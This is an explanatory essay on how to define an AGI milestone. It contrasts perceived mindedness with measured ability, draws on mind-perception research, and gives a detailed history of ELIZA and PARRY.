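# Perceived Minds and Measured Ability: How to Define an AGI Milestone

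## What an AGI milestone can measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most or all cognitive tasks. AI companies name it as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and lawmakers have started to write it into statutes. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and they disagree about both what to measure and what threshold to set. Some definitions concern the impression a system makes on people who talk to it, while others concern how widely people use it, how much money it earns, or how well it does on tests. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

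People who announce that AGI has arrived often skip the choice. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold (AGI Society, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*).

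Two weeks after the release, the science journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI to the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, is waiting for a system that learns and reasons much better than people do after reading far less. The two could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

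Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Those based on a level on a capability scale, an even profile on tests like those psychologists give to people, or efficiency in learning new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI had replaced workers. A single author picked the definitions, did the scoring and relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry little weight for the systems of late 2026. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because it appears even among the four families based on ability, so agreeing to measure ability does not settle whether a system is AGI.

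### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He cared whether these systems could replace human brains at work, and added that they need not be "conscious" (his quotation marks) or have any other competence that their job does not require.

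The term was coined again, independently, in the early 2000s, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. The AI researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, reports that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. It also quotes the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which differs from Gubrud's. The book's definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, along with the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones. A machine that ran Gubrud's factory perfectly but had no understanding of itself would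 meet his definition but not the book's.

The term "AGI" caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess, and these researchers wanted to return to the older goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone working on narrower problems was wasting their time.

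The meaning of AGI has changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", would require a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. Mitchell describes the definition narrowing to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some scientists doubt that there is anything to define. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, since different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict.

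### Three kinds of definition

One way to sort the definitions is to ask what evidence would end an argument about whether a particular system qualifies.

Under an impression-based definition, a system is AGI when people judge it to be humanlike or intelligent. For example, a rule adapted from the "imitation game" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 could count a system as AGI once judges who chat with it by text can no longer tell it from a person.

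An adoption-based definition counts a system as AGI when its use, revenue or economic effect passes a threshold. The best-known example is a clause in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI would reportedly arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this figure to documents OpenAI gave its investors.

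Under a capability-based definition, a system is AGI when its measured performance passes a threshold. For instance, the definition could require a system to beat the median adult on tests of each of the ten mental faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, from perception to social cognition.

Real definitions do not always fit a single category. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This is a test of capability, since the economy only determines which tasks count, and a system could pass it in a laboratory without earning any money. Conversely, a product could meet the reported profit threshold by earning $100 billion from a very large number of users while being unable to do most jobs. The same system could therefore count as AGI under one definition linked to OpenAI and not under the other. The profit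 threshold also refers to capability, since the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, so a dispute over it might have depended on projections as much as on accounts.

"Capability" means what a system can do when tested under stated conditions, and changing those conditions can change the result a great deal. Developers usually run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the testers' standard harness, and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, tools included, but concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

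### What hangs on the milestone

If AGI were only a label, none of this would matter much. But people have attached consequences to it.

The OpenAI agreement is the plainest case. OpenAI planned from 2019 to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, and for years the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, so the definition of AGI could have decided who held those rights. Revised terms in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

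Laws have begun to use the term as well. In December 2025 the United States enacted a defence act whose section 1535 sets up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including AGI. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee was due to be formed by April 2026 and must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the act does not define AGI. The officials must therefore choose a definition or plan without one. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

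Forecasts depend more directly on the definition. Even odds of AGI by some year mean little until someone writes down the resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the event has happened. A forecaster could consistently expect machines to match people on every written test within a year and most employers to keep hiring people for decades after that. "AGI" could refer to machines matching people on the tests or to most employers no longer hiring people.

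Musser credits the term "AGI" with steering trillions of dollars of investment. Aguilera Briones concludes that whoever sets the working definition also determines when someone can say that AGI has arrived, and therefore the timing of valuations, regulation and contractual rights. A company that would profit from declaring AGI may still have a good definition, but its financial interest is a reason to want someone else to check the verdict, much as people would want an outside check on a safety standard written by the firm that must follow it.

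### Seeming minded, doing the work, being conscious

Discussions of AGI often mix up whether a system seems to have a mind, whether it can do the work, and whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superhuman intelligence or something else altogether, such as whether the machine has a soul.

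How able a system is, whether it is conscious and whether it seems conscious are separate questions. Most people think a mouse is conscious, though it can't do most human work. Gubrud's factory-running machine would be very able but might not be conscious. Whether a system seems conscious also depends partly on the observer, so two people can talk to the same chatbot and come away with opposite impressions.

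Some philosophical positions do join the questions of mind and ability. Goertzel avoided the older term "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis he wanted to attack. In Goertzel's summary, the thesis is that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Whether a fluent conversation or a high test score can show that a system has a mind depends on whether one accepts this thesis. That dispute is still open, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, but a definition of AGI does not need such a test, and Gubrud's did not use one.

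Mind perception is crediting something with mental capacities such as thinking or feeling. People do this with one another all the time, usually correctly, so the term does not imply a mistake. Perceived mindedness is how much mind observers credit a system with, whether or not it has one. Anthropomorphism is narrower: it is attributing human mental states or traits to something that is not human, as when a driver calls a car stubborn. The words used for a technology may encourage it. Mitchell points out that some of the scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, where AI research got its start, wanted to call the field "complex information processing". Scientific American speculates that people might be slower to see machines as human if AGI had a name like "advanced complex information processing".

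The ELIZA effect, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s, is the mistake of reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a computer program than its workings justify. To call something an ELIZA effect, one needs some idea of what the program's workings do justify. Users' impressions aren't enough to establish this, so someone has to examine or test the program.

People's impressions of a system can overstate or understate its ability. People saw a great deal of mind in ELIZA, for example, though it was a weak system. A program with a name, a friendly manner and a habit of saying "I" can seem thoughtful even if it cannot add two numbers or remember what the user said a minute ago. A definition of AGI based on impressions could therefore be met too early.

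People can also see little mind in a strong system. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and nobody suspects it of thinking, but it can do only one thing. Broad ability does not guarantee an impression of mind either. Imagine one capable model inside two products. The first is a companion with a voice, a sense of humour and questions about the user's day. The second works overnight with no chat window and leaves a finished tax return in a folder. If both have the same tools, they can do the same things. The companion would probably strike most people as having more of a mind, though the tax return may be the harder piece of work. People also tend to stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines have it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Musser describes the field redrawing the line between machine and human after chess, after the board game Go and again after chatbots. If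 people's impressions set the milestone, a machine could pass every existing test of ability and still not count.

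## Why people see minds in machines

Psychologists studied how readily people see minds in things long before chatbots existed. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance at a time on a lit glass plate and photographing each position.

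They asked the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The other woman described triangles and rectangles almost throughout, but was calling the large triangle "he" by the end. They told a second group of 36 to treat the movements as the actions of persons. All but one called the large triangle something like aggressive, mean or a bully, and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman.

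Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced which interpretation, not whether viewers' answers were correct. Some of these features were very simple. Viewers saw a blow when the large triangle rushed up to the small one and stopped on contact, and the small one immediately moved off in the same direction. They always saw the shapes pushing the door, never the reverse, because the shapes moved on their own elsewhere in the film and the door never did. When one shape moved behind another, viewers used the rest of the story to decide whether it was chasing or following. Once they saw a shape as the source of its own movement, they almost automatically gave it a motive.

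A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. In one, an executioner comes to a prisoner's cell, and in another, parents quarrel over a child.

The viewers' interpretation was understandable. Heider and Simmel's own list of scenes includes a fight and a chase, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. A person had planned the movements, and the viewers' mistake, if it was one, was to attribute the plan to the cardboard shapes. Something similar may happen with a language model, which learns from text written by people who did have intentions and feelings.

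### Two dimensions of mind

Saying that people see "a mind" doesn't specify what they think it can do. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) investigated this with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans, from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain, and asked which of two characters had more of it, for all 78 possible pairs. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

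Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters, using factor analysis, which reduces many correlated measures to a few underlying ones. They found two factors, which they called experience and agency. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory and planning. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

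The two dimensions went with different moral judgments, agency with responsibility and experience with protection from harm. When respondents chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). When they chose which one it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. Theriault and Young (2014) give a robot as an example of a mind that seems high in one dimension and low in the other, since people may think it can form complex goals but doubt that it can feel pain or fear.

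The two-dimension finding is well known, but the evidence for exactly two dimensions is limited. The analysis covered only 13 characters, and experience accounted for 88% of the variation, against 8% for agency. The separation between the two may depend largely on a few unusual characters, including God. Some capacities also don't fit clearly into either dimension. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports loadings, which show how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension. Hunger belongs almost wholly to experience (0.97 against 0.15) and self-control to agency (0.97 against 0.18). But consciousness and thought, two of the words people argue about most in discussions of AI, load almost equally on both dimensions (0.71 and 0.69 for consciousness, 0.68 and 0.73 for thought).

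Respondents also never met Kismet. They judged it from a photo and a short description, which said that the robot "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and answers with "his own". The description therefore implied that the robot had something of a mind before anyone answered a question. Still, the distinction between agency and experience is useful for AGI. The claim that a system can do most cognitive work concerns memory, planning, communication and thought, which all belong to agency, so a user who is moved by a chatbot's apparent sadness has learned nothing about how well it plans.

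### Who sees a mind, and when

People see minds in some machines but not others, and some people do so far more than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) trace this variation to three causes in *On seeing human*. The first is knowledge. People know a great deal about being human and very little about being anything else, so they use the human case as a template for an unfamiliar agent, especially if it seems to fit. The second is the wish to explain and predict what the agent will do, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, which they call sociality motivation.

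All three causes apply to chatbots. A chatbot talks, and until recently only people held conversations. Even its programmers find its behaviour hard to predict from its code, so a user who wants to know what it will do next has a practical reason to ask what it "wants". A lonely user may also want company. The last two causes depend on the user, so the same chatbot can seem like a person to one user and a search box to another.

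The motives may also affect what kind of mind people see. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) notes that people who want control and predictability often find them by anthropomorphizing God or by seeing other people as having especially many thoughts and intentions. It then examines whether the wish to predict and the wish for company draw attention to different dimensions of mind. If they do, an office worker whose AI agent files expenses could see mainly plans in the same model where a user of a companion app sees mainly feelings.

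Evolution may explain why people more often see agents that aren't there than miss ones that are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the psychologist Justin Barrett's version of this idea. Mistaking a predator for a wind-blown bush may be fatal, while the opposite mistake wastes only a moment, so people have come to detect agents too readily. This is plausible, but it explains false alarms about predators better than it explains why people see minds in chatbots, since few people fear overlooking a person in a program such as a word processor.

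### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford studied how people respond socially to computers, an approach researchers call "Computers Are Social Actors". According to *Talking body*, Reeves and Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people don't automatically distinguish real life from its imitation in media, so they respond socially, without deliberating, to anything that mimics human social traits.

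One of the experiments bears directly on how people judge ability. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues gave 48 people a personality test, classed them as dominant or submissive, and had each work through a problem with a computer. In one version, the computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. In the other, it used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both versions gave the same information, and the researchers had written every response in advance, with no AI involved.

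The participants recognised the two personalities. Neither personality seemed more competent overall, but participants rated the computer as significantly more competent, and were more satisfied with their own performance, when its personality matched theirs. The match therefore raised the computer's competence rating without any change in what it could do. The study was small, with 48 people in four groups, but it held the information fixed.

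In a better-known study of politeness, people rated a computer more favourably when the questionnaire appeared on that computer than when it appeared on another machine or on paper, much as they would be kinder about a colleague when speaking to them directly. The result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023) directly repeated the field's original study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect has disappeared among adults aged 18 to 29 but persists in older ones, particularly those aged 43 to 51. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Are People Polite to Computers?*, lists only one attempt to reproduce the politeness study in another form, a 2020 study with robots, which failed.

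Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new. If so, people could come to respond less socially to chatbots too, as a generation grows up with them. This is uncertain because a chatbot supplies many more social signals than a 1990s desktop did. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that users still judge polite AI systems more trustworthy.

Even the original findings do not show that people believed the computers had minds. In a 2000 review of the work, Nass and Moon described the responses as overlearned social habits and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain them. A person can thank a cash machine without believing it has a mind. Experiments on social behaviour toward machines are therefore weaker evidence of whether people see minds in them than direct answers to survey questions.

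### Why perception and ability come apart

In these theories, people form an impression of a machine by combining cues, such as movement, a voice, an apology or a correct answer, with their own knowledge and wishes. They can't observe the machine's ability directly, so ability affects their impression only when it changes the cues.

Many of the cues that lead people to see a mind in a machine require almost no ability. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts humanlike features of ChatGPT's responses into 17 types, with examples such as "Glad you enjoyed it!" and "I apologize for the confusion". A programmer could have put either phrase into a 1970s computer game. One of the 17 types, reasoning, can show real ability, but only if the user asks for something that requires it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday poems would probably not notice if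 its maker replaced the model with one that could prove theorems.

Fluent language was once an excellent cue that a speaker had a mind. Capraro (2026) points out in *LLMorphism* that for most of history, open-ended, meaningful language came overwhelmingly from humans, so it made sense to rely on this cue. A worked example with invented figures shows how good the cue was and how it failed.

Suppose someone receives a text and, before reading it, thinks it equally likely that a person or a program wrote it. Suppose also that 95% of people write fluently and 0.1% of programs do. If the text is fluent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the initial odds by the ratio of those rates, 0.95/0.001 = 950. The odds of a human author rise from 1:1 to 950:1, which is a probability of 950/951, or about 99.9%.

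As programs improve, the probability that a fluent text has a human author drops. It is about 90% if 10% of programs write fluently and about 66% if 50% do. When programs are fluent 95% of the time, as often as people, the ratio is exactly 1 and the probability stays at its starting value of 50%, so fluency no longer helps the observer tell who wrote the text. With programs that fluent, if nine in ten of the texts came from programs, a fluent one would have a 10% chance of a human author.

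The reader's habits may not have kept up. Someone who still assumes that only one program in a thousand is fluent will be 99.9% sure that a fluent text has a human author, and will be wrong half the time. Their reasoning is no worse than before, but the share of programs that are fluent has risen.

The example is about authorship, and most people who open a chatbot already know that a program is answering. Freire and colleagues argue that knowing this may not stop people from responding as if to a humanlike mind. They call the impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

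More ability can even make a system seem less human. If 1% of people and 90% of programs could answer some difficult question within five seconds, a quick correct answer would leave only about a 1% chance that it came from a person. Judges can therefore look for such answers to detect a machine, and a machine is more likely to pass if it responds slowly.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the opposite error. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

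In the November 2025 Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, perhaps superhuman. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people dismiss each skill AI acquires as mechanical to keep intelligence for themselves.

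Vanity may well be part of why people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence once a machine mastered it, but they were also right to stop. Among people, being very good at chess goes with other strengths, such as planning, concentration and the ability to learn, so it was decent evidence of general intelligence, just as fluency was decent evidence of a human author. That evidence lost its value when a machine played superb chess and could do nothing else.

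Critics go wrong if they discount each skill separately and never consider the skills together. A program that can only play chess is narrow, but one that also translates, passes law exams and writes software might be general, even if critics have dismissed each of those skills individually. If Tesler's remark were taken as a rule, AGI would be impossible by definition, because anything a machine managed to do would no longer count as intelligence.

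Knowing how a machine works adds to the effect. Epley and colleagues theorize that people credit an agent with a mind partly because they want to explain what it does. Someone who can explain a chess move by a search through millions of positions doesn't need to credit the program with cunning. But every skill has some mechanism, including a grandmaster's, so explaining a skill doesn't show that it is fake. Knowing the mechanism should lower one's opinion of a system when it reveals a limit. For instance, a program that finds its answers in a stored table will fail on any question the table doesn't cover.

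### When prediction is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the view, assumed so far, that an observer who sees a mind is guessing about a hidden fact. We can predict what a thing will do from physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. This is the only practical method for playing against a chess program, because a player cannot trace its code during a game but can reason that it wants to protect its queen.

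Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that if crediting a system with beliefs reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations, then the system has beliefs, because that is all having beliefs amounts to. Many people would accept such beliefs only as a useful fiction. Dennett's argument is the best case for taking people's attributions of mind seriously. It also fits how people treat one another, since they decide that a neighbour believes it will rain without examining the neighbour's brain. The 2026 argument in Nature that AGI is already here is based on behaviour too.

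Dennett's standard is demanding, though, as Heider and Simmel's film shows. Crediting the large triangle with anger makes the film easy to describe but doesn't help predict anything after the last frame, because the cardboard shapes will never do anything else. When the film ran backwards, some viewers who described the three shapes circling the house said the large triangle was leading the other two, while others said the other two were chasing it. Several sets of motives fitted the movements about equally well, so the movements gave no reason to prefer one of them.

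A short chat has the same weakness. Suppose one account of a system is that it has stable beliefs and goals, and the rival account is that it produces replies that sound right. Both predict a friendly answer to a friendly message, so twenty friendly answers don't help decide between them. More varied tests can, such as returning to a topic an hour later, or giving the system new information and checking whether its plans change accordingly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first account predicts success on 90% of such tests and the second on 60%. Three successes in three tests would multiply the odds of the first account against the second by about 3.4, and 18 successes in 20 would multiply them by about 92. This assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't in a single conversation.

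Researchers disagree about whether language models meet the standard. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of talking to an agent quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives a long conversation with a large language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even consistency wouldn't prove the impression right, since a better imitation might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. Dennett could accept the first point, which concerns failed predictions and can be settled by testing. The second depends on beliefs being something more than successful prediction, which he denied.

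Anyone who uses Dennett's view to argue that a chatbot has a mind needs predictions made in advance, in many settings, with a record of the failures, which is close to a capability test. A strong impression after ten minutes of conversation isn't enough. Successful predictions would also establish only beliefs and goals, the agency side of the mind. Someone could predict everything a system does by crediting it with plans and still not know whether it can feel pain.

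## Case reports from ELIZA to companion chatbots

ELIZA is the best-known early case of people seeing a mind in a conversational program, and the easiest to check because its author published the rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program in the mid-1960s and explained it in *ELIZA* (1966). He hoped that once readers saw how it worked, they would consider it a curiosity rather than intelligent. He wanted to produce the AI effect on purpose, and he thought few programs needed it more.

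A user typed a message on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and ELIZA typed a reply. It followed a script, a list of keywords and rules kept separate from the program. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them.

ELIZA scanned each message for keywords. Some keywords had a rank, and the highest-ranking one determined the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. "Computer" had the highest rank in the DOCTOR script, so a user who mentioned computers might get "Do computers worry you". Each keyword had decomposition rules, which are templates that split a sentence into numbered parts. Each template had reassembly rules, which built a reply from those parts and stock words.

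The DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper is complete enough to work through by hand, for example, with the message "My mother takes care of me".

1. ELIZA swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. The only keyword with reply rules is "my", with a rank of 2.
3. The first template for "my" looks for "your" followed at some point by a word with the tag "family", which the script attaches to "mother". It matches. Part 4 is "mother", and part 5 is everything after it, "takes care of you".
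4. The template has four replies, which ELIZA uses in turn: "Tell me more about your family", "Who else in your family" plus part 5, "Your" plus part 4, and "What else comes to mind when you think of your" plus part 4.
5. ELIZA used the first of these one message earlier, so it now prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

This reply appears in the conversation Weizenbaum published. It sounds attentive, but the program's only information about mothers is the tag. At the same point in the list, "My mother died on Tuesday" would have produced "Who else in your family died on Tuesday", and "My mother is a prime number" would have produced "Who else in your family is a prime number".

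If a message had no keyword, ELIZA usually printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", but it could also reuse something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program stored a reworded copy of the sentence. Near the end of the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which matches nothing, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had retrieved the oldest sentence in its store, though a reader might take the question for a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that any other continuity a reader saw in the dialogue was "entirely illusionary", since every other reply depended only on the message just before it.

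Weizenbaum acknowledged that ELIZA's script contained some knowledge of the world. Answering "Everybody hates me" by asking whom in particular depends on a theory of what people mean by "everybody". But the theory was Weizenbaum's, and ELIZA could apply it only where he had written a rule.

### What people did with ELIZA

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows about boats and has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum told people before their first conversation to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist. He found that the replies deteriorated quickly when people dropped the role, so the impression of understanding depended a good deal on his instructions.

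Weizenbaum's 1966 paper has only one sentence about people who mistook ELIZA for a human. He wrote that some subjects had been very hard to convince that it was not, but did not say how many or what he had told them beforehand.

The best-known story about ELIZA comes from Weizenbaum's 1967 paper. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he drew a much stronger conclusion from such incidents, writing that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

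The secretary's request doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her. People want privacy for a diary without thinking that it understands them, and few would want their employer watching them type about their private life. She may have felt understood or only been embarrassed. Nobody seems to have published her own account.

Some psychiatrists, including the Stanford psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby, responded to ELIZA by proposing to use conversational programs with real patients. In 1966, Colby and two colleagues wrote that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted by EMHIC Global). Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists in the Cambridge area were "instant converts", although Gardner Quarton's group at Massachusetts General Hospital was cautious. In 1967, Weizenbaum objected mainly that the technical problems were enormous,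 but his later objection was moral. A Danish manual for a copy of ELIZA, on Datamuseum.dk, quotes his astonishment that even one practising psychiatrist could want "pure technique" to replace the therapist's own understanding of the patient.

Colby's proposal concerned usefulness, and it could have been right even if the program understood nothing, just as a workbook can help an anxious person. But ELIZA gave him little evidence that patients would improve. Weizenbaum judged understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what someone says, rather than keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed this test completely, since it could not detect the contradiction if a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife.

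The name "ELIZA effect" came later, and it isn't clear who used it first. Some accounts credit Weizenbaum, but it does not appear in his 1966 or 1967 papers. Berry and Ciston trace the familiar definitions to Douglas Hofstadter and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Hofstadter wrote in 1995 of people's readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of words from a computer, and Turkle wrote in 1997 that people project their own complexity onto the program.

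### What the original code corrects

For decades almost nobody who wrote about ELIZA had seen the original program. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular copy of it in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used, after writing a few missing functions and correcting a one-character error (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). About 96% of the running code is unchanged from the printout.

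With a corrected copy of the 1966 script, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the script needed a type of rule that this earlier version of the code lacked. It also crashed on messages containing numbers, such as "you are 999 today". The rerun is good evidence that rules this simple produced replies like those in the paper. According to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*, the program is 411 lines long.

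The human half of the conversation is less reliable. Berry and Ciston found several versions in the archive, some with edits in Weizenbaum's hand. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, while in the 1966 paper it is her mother. Berry and Ciston think he probably drew on more than one conversation. Later writers have also tended to merge the "young lady" of the dialogue with the secretary. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* has the woman type the lines about her boyfriend and then ask Joe to leave, which Weizenbaum never wrote. A page at Seton Hill University quotes another version, in which the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read everyone's conversations. His 1967 account doesn't mention that either. These changes improve the story, and all of them make her seem more deceived.

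The recovered material also shows that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in a language called MAD-SLIP, not in Lisp, as many had thought. They thought so because a Lisp copy by Bernie Cosell spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, while the original sat on a machine outside the network. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of ELIZA and list several scripts besides DOCTOR, including one for teaching mathematics and a parody of Richard Nixon. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built it as a platform for studying how people interpret conversation, not as a chatbot.

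Weizenbaum's 1967 version of ELIZA is known mainly to historians, but it was more capable than the famous version that ran the DOCTOR script. It could store facts, calculate the area of a ball, and ask the user to confirm that the ball was a sphere before going on. Weizenbaum wanted programs to reveal their misunderstandings, but DOCTOR had to conceal them to keep people talking. Anthony Hay compared the early scripts and found that DOCTOR became better, step by step, at hiding what it lacked.

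### PARRY and Eugene Goostman

By the early 1970s Colby had built PARRY, a program that simulated a man with paranoid delusions. It was more complex internally than ELIZA, with levels of fear, anger and mistrust that rose or fell with what the interviewer typed and changed its replies. It could also tell a story about bookmakers and the Mafia, but it could not discuss much else.

Colby's team had psychiatrists interview both PARRY and real paranoid patients by teletype, then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, about what guessing would give. With so few replies, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36% to 66%, so the result rules out reliable detection but leaves open that psychiatrists could do somewhat better than chance.

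This is better evidence than Weizenbaum's anecdotes, because the judges were asked a question with a correct answer and Colby's team counted wrong answers as well as right ones. But the psychiatrists read transcripts and could not ask their own questions. They could also attribute evasion and abrupt changes of subject to paranoia, much as users could attribute ELIZA's ignorance to its role as a therapist. In the extreme case, a program that printed nothing would perfectly imitate a patient who refuses to speak. The psychiatrists credited PARRY with a disturbed human mind, but the program had a rough model of one narrow part of how such a person talks.

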